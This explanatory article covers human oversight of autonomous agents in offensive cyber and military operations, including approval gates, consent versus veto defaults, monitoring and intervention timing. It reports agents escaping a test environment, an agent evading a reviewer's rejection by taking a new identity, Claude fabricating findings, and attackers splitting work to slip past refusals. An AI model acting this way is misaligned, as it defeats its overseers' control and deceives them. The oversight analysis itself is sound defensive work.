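# Human oversight and interruption of autonomous agents during multi-stage offensive actions

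## Multi-stage operations and the human's place in them

Human oversight of an offensive operation means that people approve the operation, watch it and can stop it. For most of the history of war and computer intrusion, this needed little planning because people carried out the steps themselves and could simply stop. An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out its own sequence of actions towards a goal, with no human choosing each step, so people can no longer stop the operation just by stopping their own work. In cyber operations, the agent is usually a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, connected to software that lets it run commands on other computers. In war, it may be a drone that looks for its own target. The operator is the person with the authority and the means to approve, pause or stop the agent.

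An offensive action is one meant to enter, damage, disable or destroy something that belongs to someone else, by software or by force. It is offensive even if the owner has given permission, so a tester hired by a bank to break into its network takes offensive actions, though lawful ones. A bank that disconnects its own infected laptop is not taking an offensive action, because it owns the laptop.

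### Why attacks come in stages

An attacker has to locate a target before reaching it, and reach it before acting on it. Armed forces call this sequence a kill chain. In 2011, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, then at the defence company Lockheed Martin, applied the idea to computer intrusions in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. The paper calls the process a chain because a failure at any link interrupts the whole, so defenders need to break only one. Likewise, an operator who has doubts about an agent can refuse to let it continue at each move from one stage to the next.

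Their model has seven phases, some of which concern how attackers prepare their tools. A five-stage version is enough for following an agent's progress:

| Stage | What the agent does | What remains if it stops here |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Collects information about the target from outside | The attacker knows more than before |
| Entry | Gets into one computer or account | One way in, which the owner must find and close |
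| Gaining privileges | Obtains an administrator's rights | Accounts and passwords that the owner can no longer trust |
| Spread | Moves to other machines | A whole network to check |
| Theft or damage | Copies data out, or alters or destroys it | Copies that nobody can call back, or losses that only a backup can repair |

Each step down the table is an escalation, meaning a move to a stage with wider reach, greater harm or less chance of reversal. The point of no return is the moment after which stopping the agent no longer prevents a particular harm, so it differs from one harm to another. For theft, it comes when the data leave the network, and for destruction, when the agent starts deleting something that has no backup. It can come earlier, at the spread stage, if the agent has left software on other machines that keeps working by itself, because stopping the agent no longer stops the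 harm that software does.

An agent can carry out every stage in the table on one instruction. In July 2026 the security company Cato Networks gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a single prompt and a test network built to resemble a typical company's. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Single Prompt Enables ChatGPT to Execute Full Cyber-Attack Chain, Researchers Claim*, the agent went from reconnaissance to copying data out, and in the fastest case it gained administrator rights in about 40 minutes. When an expected route failed, it changed its plan. Cato cautioned that its test network does not represent every company's.

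The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six steps in the military sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means noticing something that might be worth attacking, fixing means establishing where it is, and tracking means keeping it under observation. Targeting, in this narrow sense, means matching it with a suitable weapon. Engaging means attacking it, and assessing means examining what the attack did.

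*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives the timeline of an air strike on Saddam Hussein, the Iraqi president. Around 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, a report placed him in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course to strike, and by 3 p.m. the bombs had left a large crater. Hussein survived, and American troops captured him that December. Anyone who doubted the report had to say so before the aircraft released its bombs, because nobody could recall them after that. The point of no return comes somewhat later for a missile that still accepts an abort order in flight.

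An intrusion does some harm at every stage from entry onwards, so even a late stop usually prevents some of it. In an air strike, the first four steps leave the target intact and nearly all the harm occurs in the fifth. A stop that comes one minute too late prevents no harm at that target, though an honest assessment afterwards may prevent a second strike based on the same mistake.

Real operations are also less orderly than the lists. The U.S. Air Force describes targeting as iterative and sometimes parallel, and advises commanders to consider running the steps simultaneously when a target may be gone in minutes. Agents can work on many targets at once, so a single operation can be doing reconnaissance on one company while copying data out of another. Whoever approves each new stage then has to do so separately for each target, which is much more work.

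### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop if the agent cannot take a given action until a person approves it, and on the loop if the agent acts unless a person who is watching stops it. The human is out of the loop if nobody is in a position to approve or stop the action.

The terms "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop" fit single stages of an operation better than whole weapons or AI systems, though people often apply them to the whole. For example, an air force might send an armed drone to hunt for a missile launcher. During the search, the drone picks its own route and marks vehicles that look like the launcher, while an operator watches and can call it back, so the human is on the loop. The drone cannot fire at a vehicle until the operator approves, so at that stage the human is in the loop. For the last twenty seconds of its flight, the missile steers itself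 and accepts no commands, so the human is out of the loop. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise the drone as keeping a human in the loop, even though a critic could accurately call its missile autonomous.

A human on the loop can stop an agent's action only if there is time to notice it and intervene. If the agent finishes in two seconds and the human needs ten seconds to notice, the human is out of the loop, regardless of their official role.

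Computer intrusions used to require people. Hutchins and colleagues noted that the intrusions they studied depended on manual work, with attackers having "hands on the keyboard" inside the network once they had a connection into it. An agent does this work in their place. Machines had already done part of it in 2016, at a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, where competing systems found flaws, repaired their own and exploited their rivals' without supervision. But *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) points out that those systems did not generalise beyond the contest's specifications.

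### How autonomous cyber agents are in late 2026

The strongest AI models can now take over a hardened network in a test with no human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The conditions favoured the models, because AISI had switched off their misuse safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave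 the models more inside access at the start than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Attackers are already using agents, with weaker results so far. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* describes Google's first sighting of an attacker's system that finds and exploits software flaws without human intervention. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. It found that the attacks had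 become faster, more persistent and cheaper, but involved no new kinds of weakness.

### Who can stop the agent

That depends on whose agent it is, and on whether it is doing what its operator wanted.

Suppose first that a government or a company sets an agent on a target, and the agent does as intended. The operator and their superiors can stop it at any stage before the point of no return, so effective oversight depends on their judging correctly when to do so. Such operations may soon involve private companies. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* reports that a US presidential memorandum of August 2026 sets up a programme in which companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups under federal control. The memorandum does not rule out using agents for these operations.

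An agent may instead exceed its instructions, as when OpenAI's models left a test environment in 2026 and broke into the company Hugging Face. The operator can still stop the agent but may not know it needs stopping. The people affected may notice sooner, but they can only block particular steps and cannot halt the agent. In a test AISI ran in July 2026, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human reviewer rejected the code. The agent then took on a new identity and continued, as Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* recounts.

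In the remaining case, an attacker runs the agent and the victim must stop it. The agent is acting as the attacker intends, so the attacker has no wish to interrupt it. The victim has no authority over the agent and can only break the chain of actions by isolating machines, closing accounts and cutting connections. The company that supplies the model can sometimes help by closing the attacker's account if it notices the attack. In September 2025 Anthropic detected that someone was using its model Claude to attack several networks at once, an operation that Dotterrer and colleagues call the first documented autonomous cyber attack.

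That help has limits. The security company Symantec captured the instructions of an agent designed to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The agent ran on AI services hijacked from strangers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. The owner of a hijacked service has to close it, but may not know of the hijacking. No supplier can switch off an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Haigh, quoted by Help Net Security, expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. If that is right, more victims will have to manage without a supplier's help.

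### What an intervention needs

Anyone trying to stop an agent needs a signal that something is wrong, an understanding of what the signal means, the authority to act on it, and a stop mechanism that works. All four have to be in place within the intervention window, the time between the first sign of trouble and the point of no return. The attempt fails if any one is missing, so oversight can be unreliable even when each requirement is usually met. If each were in place nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all four would be in place only about two times out of three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

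Warnings can come late even when people are monitoring the agents. According to Engadget, the agents in AISI's July test began taking unsanctioned actions on 25 July, and the institute's monitoring flagged data leaving the test environment on the morning of 28 July. Detection is inherently late for a victim. Hutchins and colleagues observe that defenders who detect an intrusion at one stage can assume that the earlier stages have already succeeded.

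Understanding is harder to provide than a signal, because the same action can be routine or disastrous depending on its target. An agent that scans a practice network is doing its job, but the same scan against a real company may be a crime, and the log entries could look much alike. Air forces face the same difficulty in deciding whether a vehicle is what it seems. The U.S. Air Force considers positive identification, the observation and analysis of a target's characteristics, crucial to treating a target as valid. According to Dotterrer and colleagues, much of the mistrust between operators and cyber agents arises because people cannot see how an AI system reaches its decisions.

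Authority concerns who may stop an operation and how far that person is from it. For strikes planned in advance, the U.S. Air Force has a senior commander approve the missions and then passes the authority to engage down to the crews who fly them. Detailed planning normally begins 72 hours before the day of execution, so the crew may be the only people able to notice that the situation has changed. A night-shift analyst who sees an agent misbehave but must wake a director before intervening has the signal and perhaps the understanding, but cannot act on them until the director answers. Sometimes there is no time for that call. In one August 2026 campaign, described in TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, an attacker who probably used AI tools went from a first foothold to administrator control of the network within minutes.

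Stopping an agent works only if it leaves a safe state, meaning that the halted operation does no further harm even if no one attends to it. Switching off a drone's engine in mid-air does not leave a safe state, and neither does halting an intrusion halfway if the entrance stays open for another attacker. Just Security recommends that, before testing begins, developers build in ways to intervene on, constrain or shut down any agents in the new American programme, and that operators be trained to use these controls.

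## Approval gates between stages

An approval gate is a point where an agent must wait for a person's consent before continuing. In a multi-stage attack, the natural place for a gate is between stages. How well a gate protects also depends on what the operator can see and what the agent does if nobody answers.

### How a gate works

Suppose a bank hires a security firm to test its network. The firm's agent has finished reconnaissance, and its next planned step is to enter through a payroll server. At the gate, it submits a request that names the server, the action, the reason for it, the likely effects and how to undo them. The software running the agent holds the command until the request is answered. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents inside companies, describes this pause as separating the agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's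 authority to let it run.

The operator then reads the request. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises customers to show reviewers the background in the same authenticated interface where they approve or deny requests, and to organize it around the factors that should determine the decision. For the payroll server, those would include whether the bank agreed to have it tested and whether the bank's payday is tomorrow.

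Many gates let a reviewer only approve or refuse. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey covering 15 systems that pause for approval, also found some with options in between, such as a warning or a demand for a stronger check. Some gates also offer more than one way to refuse. CodeWall sells an agent for penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). According to its documentation, *Guardrails*, a reviewer who refuses can either cancel the run or have the agent skip ahead to a report on what it has found so far. A reviewer who can still get a report loses less by refusing, and so has less reason to approve a doubtful request.

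Something other than the agent must enforce the human's decision at an approval gate. OWASP's *Safety Controls*, guidance from a non-profit foundation for software security, recommends keeping a list of permitted actions outside the model and having the surrounding software check each command against the list before sending it. It warns against relying on the model's instructions to enforce the list. A model can misread its instructions or follow contrary ones it finds in the target's files. The guidance also warns against giving the agent a general tool for running commands, because permitting that tool permits any command the model decides to run.

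An agent must not be able to change its own approval gates. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents that run scientific computing jobs and can edit files in the user's project folders without asking. Any write elsewhere in the user's home directory needs approval, because the agent could otherwise alter its own permission settings.

An approval should also cover only the action that the operator saw, and only for a limited time, because computers can change while the operator deliberates. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a short delay between checking and acting can make an agent's action go wrong. If the operator approves entry to the payroll server on Monday and the agent acts on Wednesday, the address may belong to a different machine.

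Approval gates are built around the agent rather than into it, so they are easy to add and remove. In *Policy and Technical Recommendations for Integrating Autonomy into Military Offensive Cyberspace Operations*, Wettstein (2025) built three interfaces for the same simulated cyber agent, which put the human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. CodeWall's gates between phases are off by default, so a customer can truthfully say that the product has approval gates even if no run has ever paused at one.

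### Where to put the gates

Most of the 15 systems in the survey prompt the operator to approve every action of a particular kind, such as every command that a coding agent wants to run. The operator sees exactly what the next action is, such as listing the files in a folder, but often cannot tell what it is for.

A gate can instead apply to types of action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system in which deny rules block dangerous actions, allow rules let low-risk ones through, and a person decides on the rest. CodeWall does something similar when a customer turns on approval for commands. Brute-force tools then need approval, while disk wiping stays blocked and cannot be approved. Sorting actions this way is difficult because an action's type can be a poor guide to its effect. Chen and colleagues note that a mouse click is about the simplest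 thing an agent can do, but it is high-risk if the button confirms a destructive operation.

At an approval gate between stages, a person considers the purpose of the next stage before letting the agent continue. OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026) requires approval gates at the lower two of its four levels of autonomy. *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* (2026), a critical essay on the standard, explains that an agent at the second level may chain several scans together but must get approval before moving from reconnaissance to exploitation (using a weakness to get in). At the third level, it can carry out a whole attack within boundaries a person has set beforehand.

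The standard shows what some vendors consider reasonable, which is weaker evidence than a record of gates that worked. The essay objects that employees of one company, Astra Security, wrote almost all of the standard, and that Astra sells the kind of platform the standard governs. According to OWASP's *APTS*, the overview of the standard, no organization certifies products against its 173 requirements, and outside audits are optional.

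A person can sensibly answer the question "should we break into this machine?", which is the great advantage of a gate between stages. But the gate leaves everything within a stage unsupervised. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) offers a way to fill that gap, by having people approve rules in advance instead of single actions. It defines a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that pass four tests at once:

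$$D = \{a : \sigma(a) \land \epsilon(a) \land \pi(a) \land \iota(a)\}$$

The four symbols stand for tests of meaning, evidence, procedure and institutional permission. Roughly, the action must fit what the operator asked for, rest on enough evidence, follow the agreed procedure and be allowed by the organisation. The agent can act freely inside the envelope but must ask before acting outside it. Software often cannot be certain that an action passes the tests, so more severe actions require more confidence. The bank's agent, for example, could scan a listed server without asking, but would need approval to scan one that isn't on the list.

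Reversibility should count most in deciding where to place an approval gate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) names five properties that limit how far an action may be automated, and ranks reversibility first because it "converts an error into a cost". The others are the severity of a mistake, the time available, whether anyone can check the result independently, and whether an adversary can influence what the agent sees. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an action's reversibility does not depend on who approves it. Even a director's approval cannot restore a deleted database, so the gate has to come before the deletion.

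An action's reach also matters, even when people can undo the action. Locking one employee out for a minute is a nuisance, but locking out every employee of a hospital for that long could hurt someone before anybody reverses it. An agent can therefore usually take narrow, reversible steps without asking. An action that is either irreversible or wide needs an approval gate, and one that is both should go to a more senior approver. OWASP's guidance uses similar tiers. Low-impact actions run automatically, medium-impact ones need approval within a suggested 15 minutes, and high-impact ones go to a more senior person with 30 minutes to answer. For critical actions, a senior approver must agree and an operator must confirm live.

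For some operations, the highest approver would be in government. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* recommends that high-risk American offensive operations using very capable autonomous agents require executive-level authorisation with a documented risk assessment. That would be a sensible gate before an operation begins, but a senior official is badly placed to judge, three days later, whether the agent has found the right server, so someone closer to the operation has to approve the later stages.

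### If nobody answers

Operators fall asleep, lose their connection or miss messages, so every gate needs a rule for what the agent does when the operator doesn't respond. The agent waits under consent, which keeps a human in the loop, and proceeds under veto, which leaves the human on the loop. The two kinds of gate can look almost identical on a screen, with the same request above the same two buttons.

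In the 1950s, American bomber commanders wanted their aircraft in the air as soon as there was warning of a Soviet attack, because bombers on the ground might not survive one. But the warning might be false. The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, sent to the heads of the armed services in 1958, sets out the Air Force's solution, called "Fail Safe" and later known as positive control. Crews would take off towards their targets with orders to turn back at a given point on the route unless they had received a "go" word. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* reported that the point varied with every mission, and that crews who received the "go" word still had to check it with their base and put it through several cross-checks.

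The memorandum also reports a drawback of this arrangement. In tests, the go word had reached 95% of the aircraft, so in a real war about five bombers in every hundred would have turned for home although their commanders wanted them to go on. Suppose the Air Force had chosen a veto instead, with crews flying on to their targets unless they heard a recall. With the same rate of radio failure, five bombers in every hundred would have gone on to drop nuclear weapons after a false alarm, starting a nuclear war.

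Requiring consent at a late stage also allowed the earlier stages to go faster. Because the crews would turn back by themselves, the Chief of Staff could have the alert force take off automatically in an emergency, before anyone had established whether the attack was real. He wrote that this could be done "without the slightest risk" if the alert proved false. That was too confident, because an armed bomber can crash, and an enemy who sees it coming cannot know that it will turn back. Missiles could not be recalled, so their last approval gate had to come before launch.

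A bomber cannot park at a gate until someone answers, so "wait" had to mean "go home". An agent halfway through an intrusion has a similar problem, since merely pausing does not leave a safe state. For the five stages of an intrusion, consent would therefore mean something like this:

| Passage | What the operator has to settle | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance to entry | Whether this is the right target and someone with the authority has approved an attack on it | Stay outside |
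| Entry to gaining privileges | Whether the task really needs an administrator's rights | Close the entrance and leave |
| Gaining privileges to spread | Which other machines the agent may enter, and who depends on them | Give up the rights, close the entrance and leave |
| Spread to theft or damage | Exactly what the agent will copy, alter or destroy, and whether a backup exists | Leave the data alone and withdraw from every machine |

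An agent can clean up when it withdraws only if someone has kept track of its changes. Under OWASP's guidance, the software logs each reversible change, with the state before and after it, and keeps a tested procedure for undoing it. The operator should approve this procedure when approving the agent's entry. Otherwise, if the operator does not answer a request, the agent still needs that operator's permission to clean up.

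Designers of ordinary business agents mostly choose consent as well. CodeWall cancels the run if nobody answers within 24 hours. *UPA* lets the organisation choose between ending the operation and holding it. AWS suggests passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or to management, or falling back on a safe default, typically blocking the operation. It also warns that approvals with no time limit can leave agents stalled indefinitely when reviewers are away. The OWASP standard requires a time limit with a safe default. Astra gives a limit of 15 minutes for decisions on exploitation and on moving to other machines. That seems short for a night shift, but under consent a missed deadline means losing only the progress of a test.

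The case for veto depends on speed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the review would take longer, nobody can approve each action, and the options are to give the agent more autonomy or not to automate the action. Defenders are often in this position, because an incoming attack will succeed while they wait. Attackers usually choose when to act, and most targets will still be there the next day if an operator answers late.

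Some opportunities will be lost if an agent must wait for an operator's consent before each stage. The target's owner may repair the weakness, or the target may move, and an enemy can halt the operation by cutting the operator's link. A military commander may find these drawbacks hard to accept. But if the agent proceeds unless the operator vetoes the next stage, cutting the link leaves the operation running with nobody able to stop it. A veto rule makes sense for small steps that the agent can undo, but it is a poor rule for entering a network or destroying anything.

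### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attackers have used approval gates in their own operations. In a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group, the attackers targeted about thirty organisations and breached a handful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people intervened only at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign".

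People made most of their decisions between stages. They chose the targets at the start, and later approved the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials to reach further machines, and decided which data to take and keep. They spent little time on these decisions. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while its operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, the agent spent two to six hours extracting a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

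An operation can have few approval gates. Half a dozen decisions, each taking minutes, were enough for people to direct one that ran for hours against many targets in parallel. Anthropic could see only what passed through its own model, which may be why it qualifies the number of decisions with "perhaps".

The approvers in this case were the attackers and were not trying to protect the targets, so their gates are not evidence that a few gates would restrain an agent. Anthropic gives no figure for how often the operators refused a request. They also put the gates where a mistake would hurt them rather than the victims. In the first example, the agent had already tested the weakness against the target before its operator reviewed anything. In the database example, it had created a lasting way back in and downloaded its results before the operator approved what to take. A lawful operator would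 need gates before all of those steps. Labels such as "before exploitation" and "before theft" leave a gate's position unclear until someone writes down which actions count as the start of each.

### What several gates add

Suppose a bad plan has to pass three approval gates, and the reviewer at each gate misses it with probability 0.4. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. If their mistakes are fully correlated, so that a plan that fools one reviewer fools them all, the probability is 0.6, the same as with one gate.

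Misses at real gates will usually be partly correlated. Three gates that each catch 60% of bad plans will together catch 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.936 = 0.768 of them if misses are fully correlated for half of the plans and independent for the other half. Correlation is easy to create by accident. For example, three reviewers who read the same agent-written summary will share its errors. Having one person approve at all three gates may be worse, since refusing at the second means admitting a mistake at the first. Using an AI model as one of the reviewers does not automatically help, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring how independent such a checker is of the model it checks.

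The figure of 0.936 also doesn't show when bad plans are caught. The first gate catches 60% of them, the second 24% (0.4 × 0.6) and the third 9.6%. If the gates stand before entry, spread and theft, only the first can prevent entry, and about a third of bad plans are caught after the agent has already entered the network.

Each extra gate also blocks some sound operations. If three reviewers each independently refuse 5% of sound operations by mistake, only about 86% (0.95³) pass all three gates.

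Approving every action takes far more time than making a few longer decisions. An agent in one of the 2026 incidents took some 17,600 actions. At 30 seconds each, approving them would take one person about 147 hours, or more than three and a half working weeks. Adding reviewers would not help much. At its peak, the agent in the espionage campaign often made several requests per second. At two per second and 30 seconds each, 60 people would have to review requests at the same time, and none of them would see the whole operation. Six decisions of 20 minutes each would take two hours in total, and each would get 40 times as much time as a 30-second approval.

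The 147 hours of review would not add much safety either. If one action in a thousand were harmful and reviewers missed 40% of those, about seven harmful actions would still get through. Reviewers would probably miss more as the hours went on. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face too many prompts click "approve" by reflex.

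### How gates fail, and what designers can do about it

A step can look harmless on its own and still belong to a harmful sequence. The attackers in the espionage campaign split their work into small technical tasks that Anthropic found "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Claude, which Anthropic trains to refuse harmful work, carried them out without knowing the wider purpose. A human reviewer who sees one request at a time would have much the same difficulty recognizing that purpose.

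The remedy is to judge each request together with what came before it and what it leads to. The OWASP standard requires a running score of cumulative risk, and OWASP's guidance ties the level of approval to that total, so the tenth small request can need a senior approver although the first went through automatically. In the guidance, the contribution of each action fades with time:

$$\text{current risk} = \text{base risk} \times e^{-\lambda t}$$

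Here *t* is the time in hours since the action. OWASP recommends a λ of 0.1 for standard tests, which halves the score in about seven hours. Fading makes sense for server load, which recovers when the traffic stops, but much less for data the agent has copied, because the copy is just as much of a problem a day later. A safer design would count irreversible effects in full until the operation ends.

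Operations with several agents need one shared score and one shared list of permitted targets. *Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* gives the example of an agent that attacks a target outside the agreed scope because another agent's reconnaissance made it look legitimate. A reviewer who watched either agent alone might see nothing wrong.

An approval request may also be accurate but omit the one fact that would have changed the approver's decision, such as that a hospital ward depends on the server. Or the request may be false. During the espionage campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work. The attackers had to validate its results, and a lawful operator would have to do the same.

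Designers can address much of this by taking the important facts from sources other than the agent. The gate's software can look up the machine's owner in the client's inventory and the time of its last backup in the backup system. It can show the agent's explanation beside these facts, labelled as the agent's own account. If the software cannot identify a machine's owner, it should show the operator a blank owner field and block the request until somebody fills it in. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, likewise tells buyers of such agents to insist on human approval for any ambiguous step.

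Bundled requests are harder to eliminate because bundling also reduces approval fatigue. The survey of approval systems describes IsolateGPT, a research system that groups related actions into one decision to reduce the number of prompts, while keeping each action visible. This works well if the actions are alike. It becomes a problem when a request combines nine routine scans with one deletion, and the operator approves all ten because they want the scans.

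The gate's software should group actions for approval only if they have the same target and similar consequences, and it should let the operator reject individual items. The OWASP standard recommends letting operators modify what the agent proposes, and it requires a human decision before irreversible actions. That decision should appear alone on the screen, and no earlier permission should cover it. *PegasusAI Studio* applies a similar rule to submitting computing jobs. At its "approve" setting, the agent must ask before every submission, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

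## Monitoring and the time available to intervene

Between approval gates, an agent acts without asking, and the operator can only watch and decide whether to stop it. Engineers call this supervisory control, and it is much older than AI. For example, a technician in a control room lets a pipeline run itself and steps in if the pressure looks wrong. An attacking agent is harder to watch than a pipeline because it acts faster than anyone can read and much of its normal work would look alarming in any other setting.

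### What reaches the operator

The action log is the fullest record, listing every command the agent ran and the result, but it is poor evidence if the agent can edit it. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a framework for agents that defend networks, recommends keeping the log in a vault where the agent cannot change it. The log should also include the model version, the model's confidence scores and every human override.

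Nobody can read such a log as it grows. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardened test network used 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Most of those tokens were probably earlier parts of the run that the model processed again. But if only 1% were new text, that would still be about 550,000 words, which would take about 37 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

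Network alerts come from sensors that watch traffic, so they don't depend on anything the agent writes. A sensor can detect data going to an unfamiliar address, but it can't show why the data was sent. Penetration testers also set off these sensors routinely in their normal work. An operator who attacks someone else's network has sensors only at their own end of the connection, because the target controls those at the other end and won't share what they record.

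Summaries are quick to read, so a busy operator often reads nothing else. Either the agent or a second model writes them, and a summary written by the agent repeats the agent's mistakes.

The last source is the agent's chain of thought, the text a model produces while working out its next step. It can reveal a plan to enter a forbidden machine before any harm occurs, because the agent may write out the plan before it issues the command. Logs and network sensors can show only what the agent has already begun.

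People can't keep up with everything an agent does, so software reviews it first. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is now common for one language model to review another's actions, its reasoning or both, alongside ordinary security monitoring. When the monitor detects something worrying, it can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review (AISI, *Technical primer*, 2026). An operator on the loop is therefore often watching a queue of alerts and sees the agent itself only after opening one.

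### One alert, from sensor to stop

In the earlier example, a hired firm is testing a bank's network. The times that follow are invented. At 2:00 a.m. the firm's agent uses a password it found to log in to a machine belonging to the bank's payroll supplier, which never agreed to a test. The agent starts collecting staff records, and at 3:00 it will copy them out.

The firm's network sensor compares the agent's connections with the agreed list at intervals, and it raises an alert at 2:20. The alert, which contains little more than an address, goes to a night-shift analyst who does triage, sorting alerts by whether anyone needs to act on them. By 2:50 she has found out who owns the machine, read the agent's latest commands and concluded that the agent is out of bounds.

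She has no authority to stop the test, so she phones the director, who asks some questions and orders a stop at 3:05. The agent is running on several machines, and shutting it down on all of them takes until 3:15, but the records had already left at 3:00.

Everyone in this story behaved sensibly, and they were still a quarter of an hour late. For an intervention to work,

$$t_{\text{detection}} + t_{\text{understanding}} + t_{\text{decision}} + t_{\text{execution}} < \text{intervention window}$$

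Here the left side is 20 + 30 + 15 + 10 = 75 minutes and the window is 60. The firm has to save more than 15 minutes somewhere, and different changes save them in different places:

| Design change | Term it shortens | New total |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor checks every connection as it opens | Detection, from 20 minutes to 2 | 57 |
| The alert shows the machine's owner and the agreed scope | Understanding, from 30 to 10 | 55 |
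| The analyst may order a stop herself | Decision, from 15 to 1 | 61 |
| One control halts the agent on every machine | Execution, from 10 to 1 | 66 |

Either of the first two changes would have been enough to save the records. Giving the analyst authority or improving the stop control would not have been enough alone, although the two together bring the total down to 52 minutes.

The firm could also lengthen the window by limiting how fast the agent may copy data or by requiring approval before it copies any. Requiring approval keeps the window open until somebody answers the request.

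Changing the order saves more time. If the analyst is allowed to pause the agent as soon as the alert arrives, the agent stops after 20 + 1 + 1 = 22 minutes, and she can then take her half hour to understand what happened. This works only if the pause leaves things in a safe state. It also means every false alarm interrupts the test, which matters a great deal if most alarms are false.

An average response time within the window isn't enough either, because some responses take longer than average. Suppose the firm cuts its average to 50 minutes, with a standard deviation of 15 minutes. If the times are normally distributed, about one response in four will still take longer than an hour.

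### How fast the agents work

The time available to intervene depends partly on the agent's speed. The most careful public measurements come from AISI, but its best-known series measures the length of tasks that models can complete rather than how fast they work. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, the figure was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. They solved nearly everything in the test suite, whose longest task would take an expert 12 hours, so the suite could no longer measure them properly.

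Those figures describe how much an agent can do without help. Its speed has to be timed separately, since an agent might finish an expert's 16-minute task in one minute or in forty. In one test, according to Digital Today, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to work out how a program worked, a task that AISI thought could take a human expert about 12 hours. That is about 70 times as fast, though on a single self-contained puzzle.

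Attacking a whole network takes longer. AISI's cyber ranges are simulated company networks where an agent must complete a chain of steps. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across roughly 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take an expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

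GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, the harder range of December 2026, took 42.6 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours, little more than a third as long. According to Engadget, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Designers who set response times by the speed of today's agents should probably expect to revise them within months.

Fifteen hours is plenty of time for a 75-minute response if the first sign of trouble comes early. The agents in Zero Energy spent effort forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools, and an operator with doubts could have stopped them during any of this work. But the time available to intervene starts only at the first sign that something is wrong, which may come near the end.

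The Last Ones illustrates how far an agent could get before a late response takes effect. At 20 hours for 32 steps, the expert averages about 37 minutes a step. An agent working ten times as fast, a speed assumed here rather than measured, would average less than four minutes a step. At that pace, a 75-minute response would take effect 20 steps after the first sign.

Real networks may slow agents down and produce more warnings than Zero Energy, which was undefended apart from automated protection on its machines. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of tests published in June, found that agents left warning signals when defences put them under pressure. It also found them far from reliable at carrying out attacks from start to finish, but the December results have overtaken that finding. Tests on a range without defenders can't show whether the newest models leave as many warning signals.

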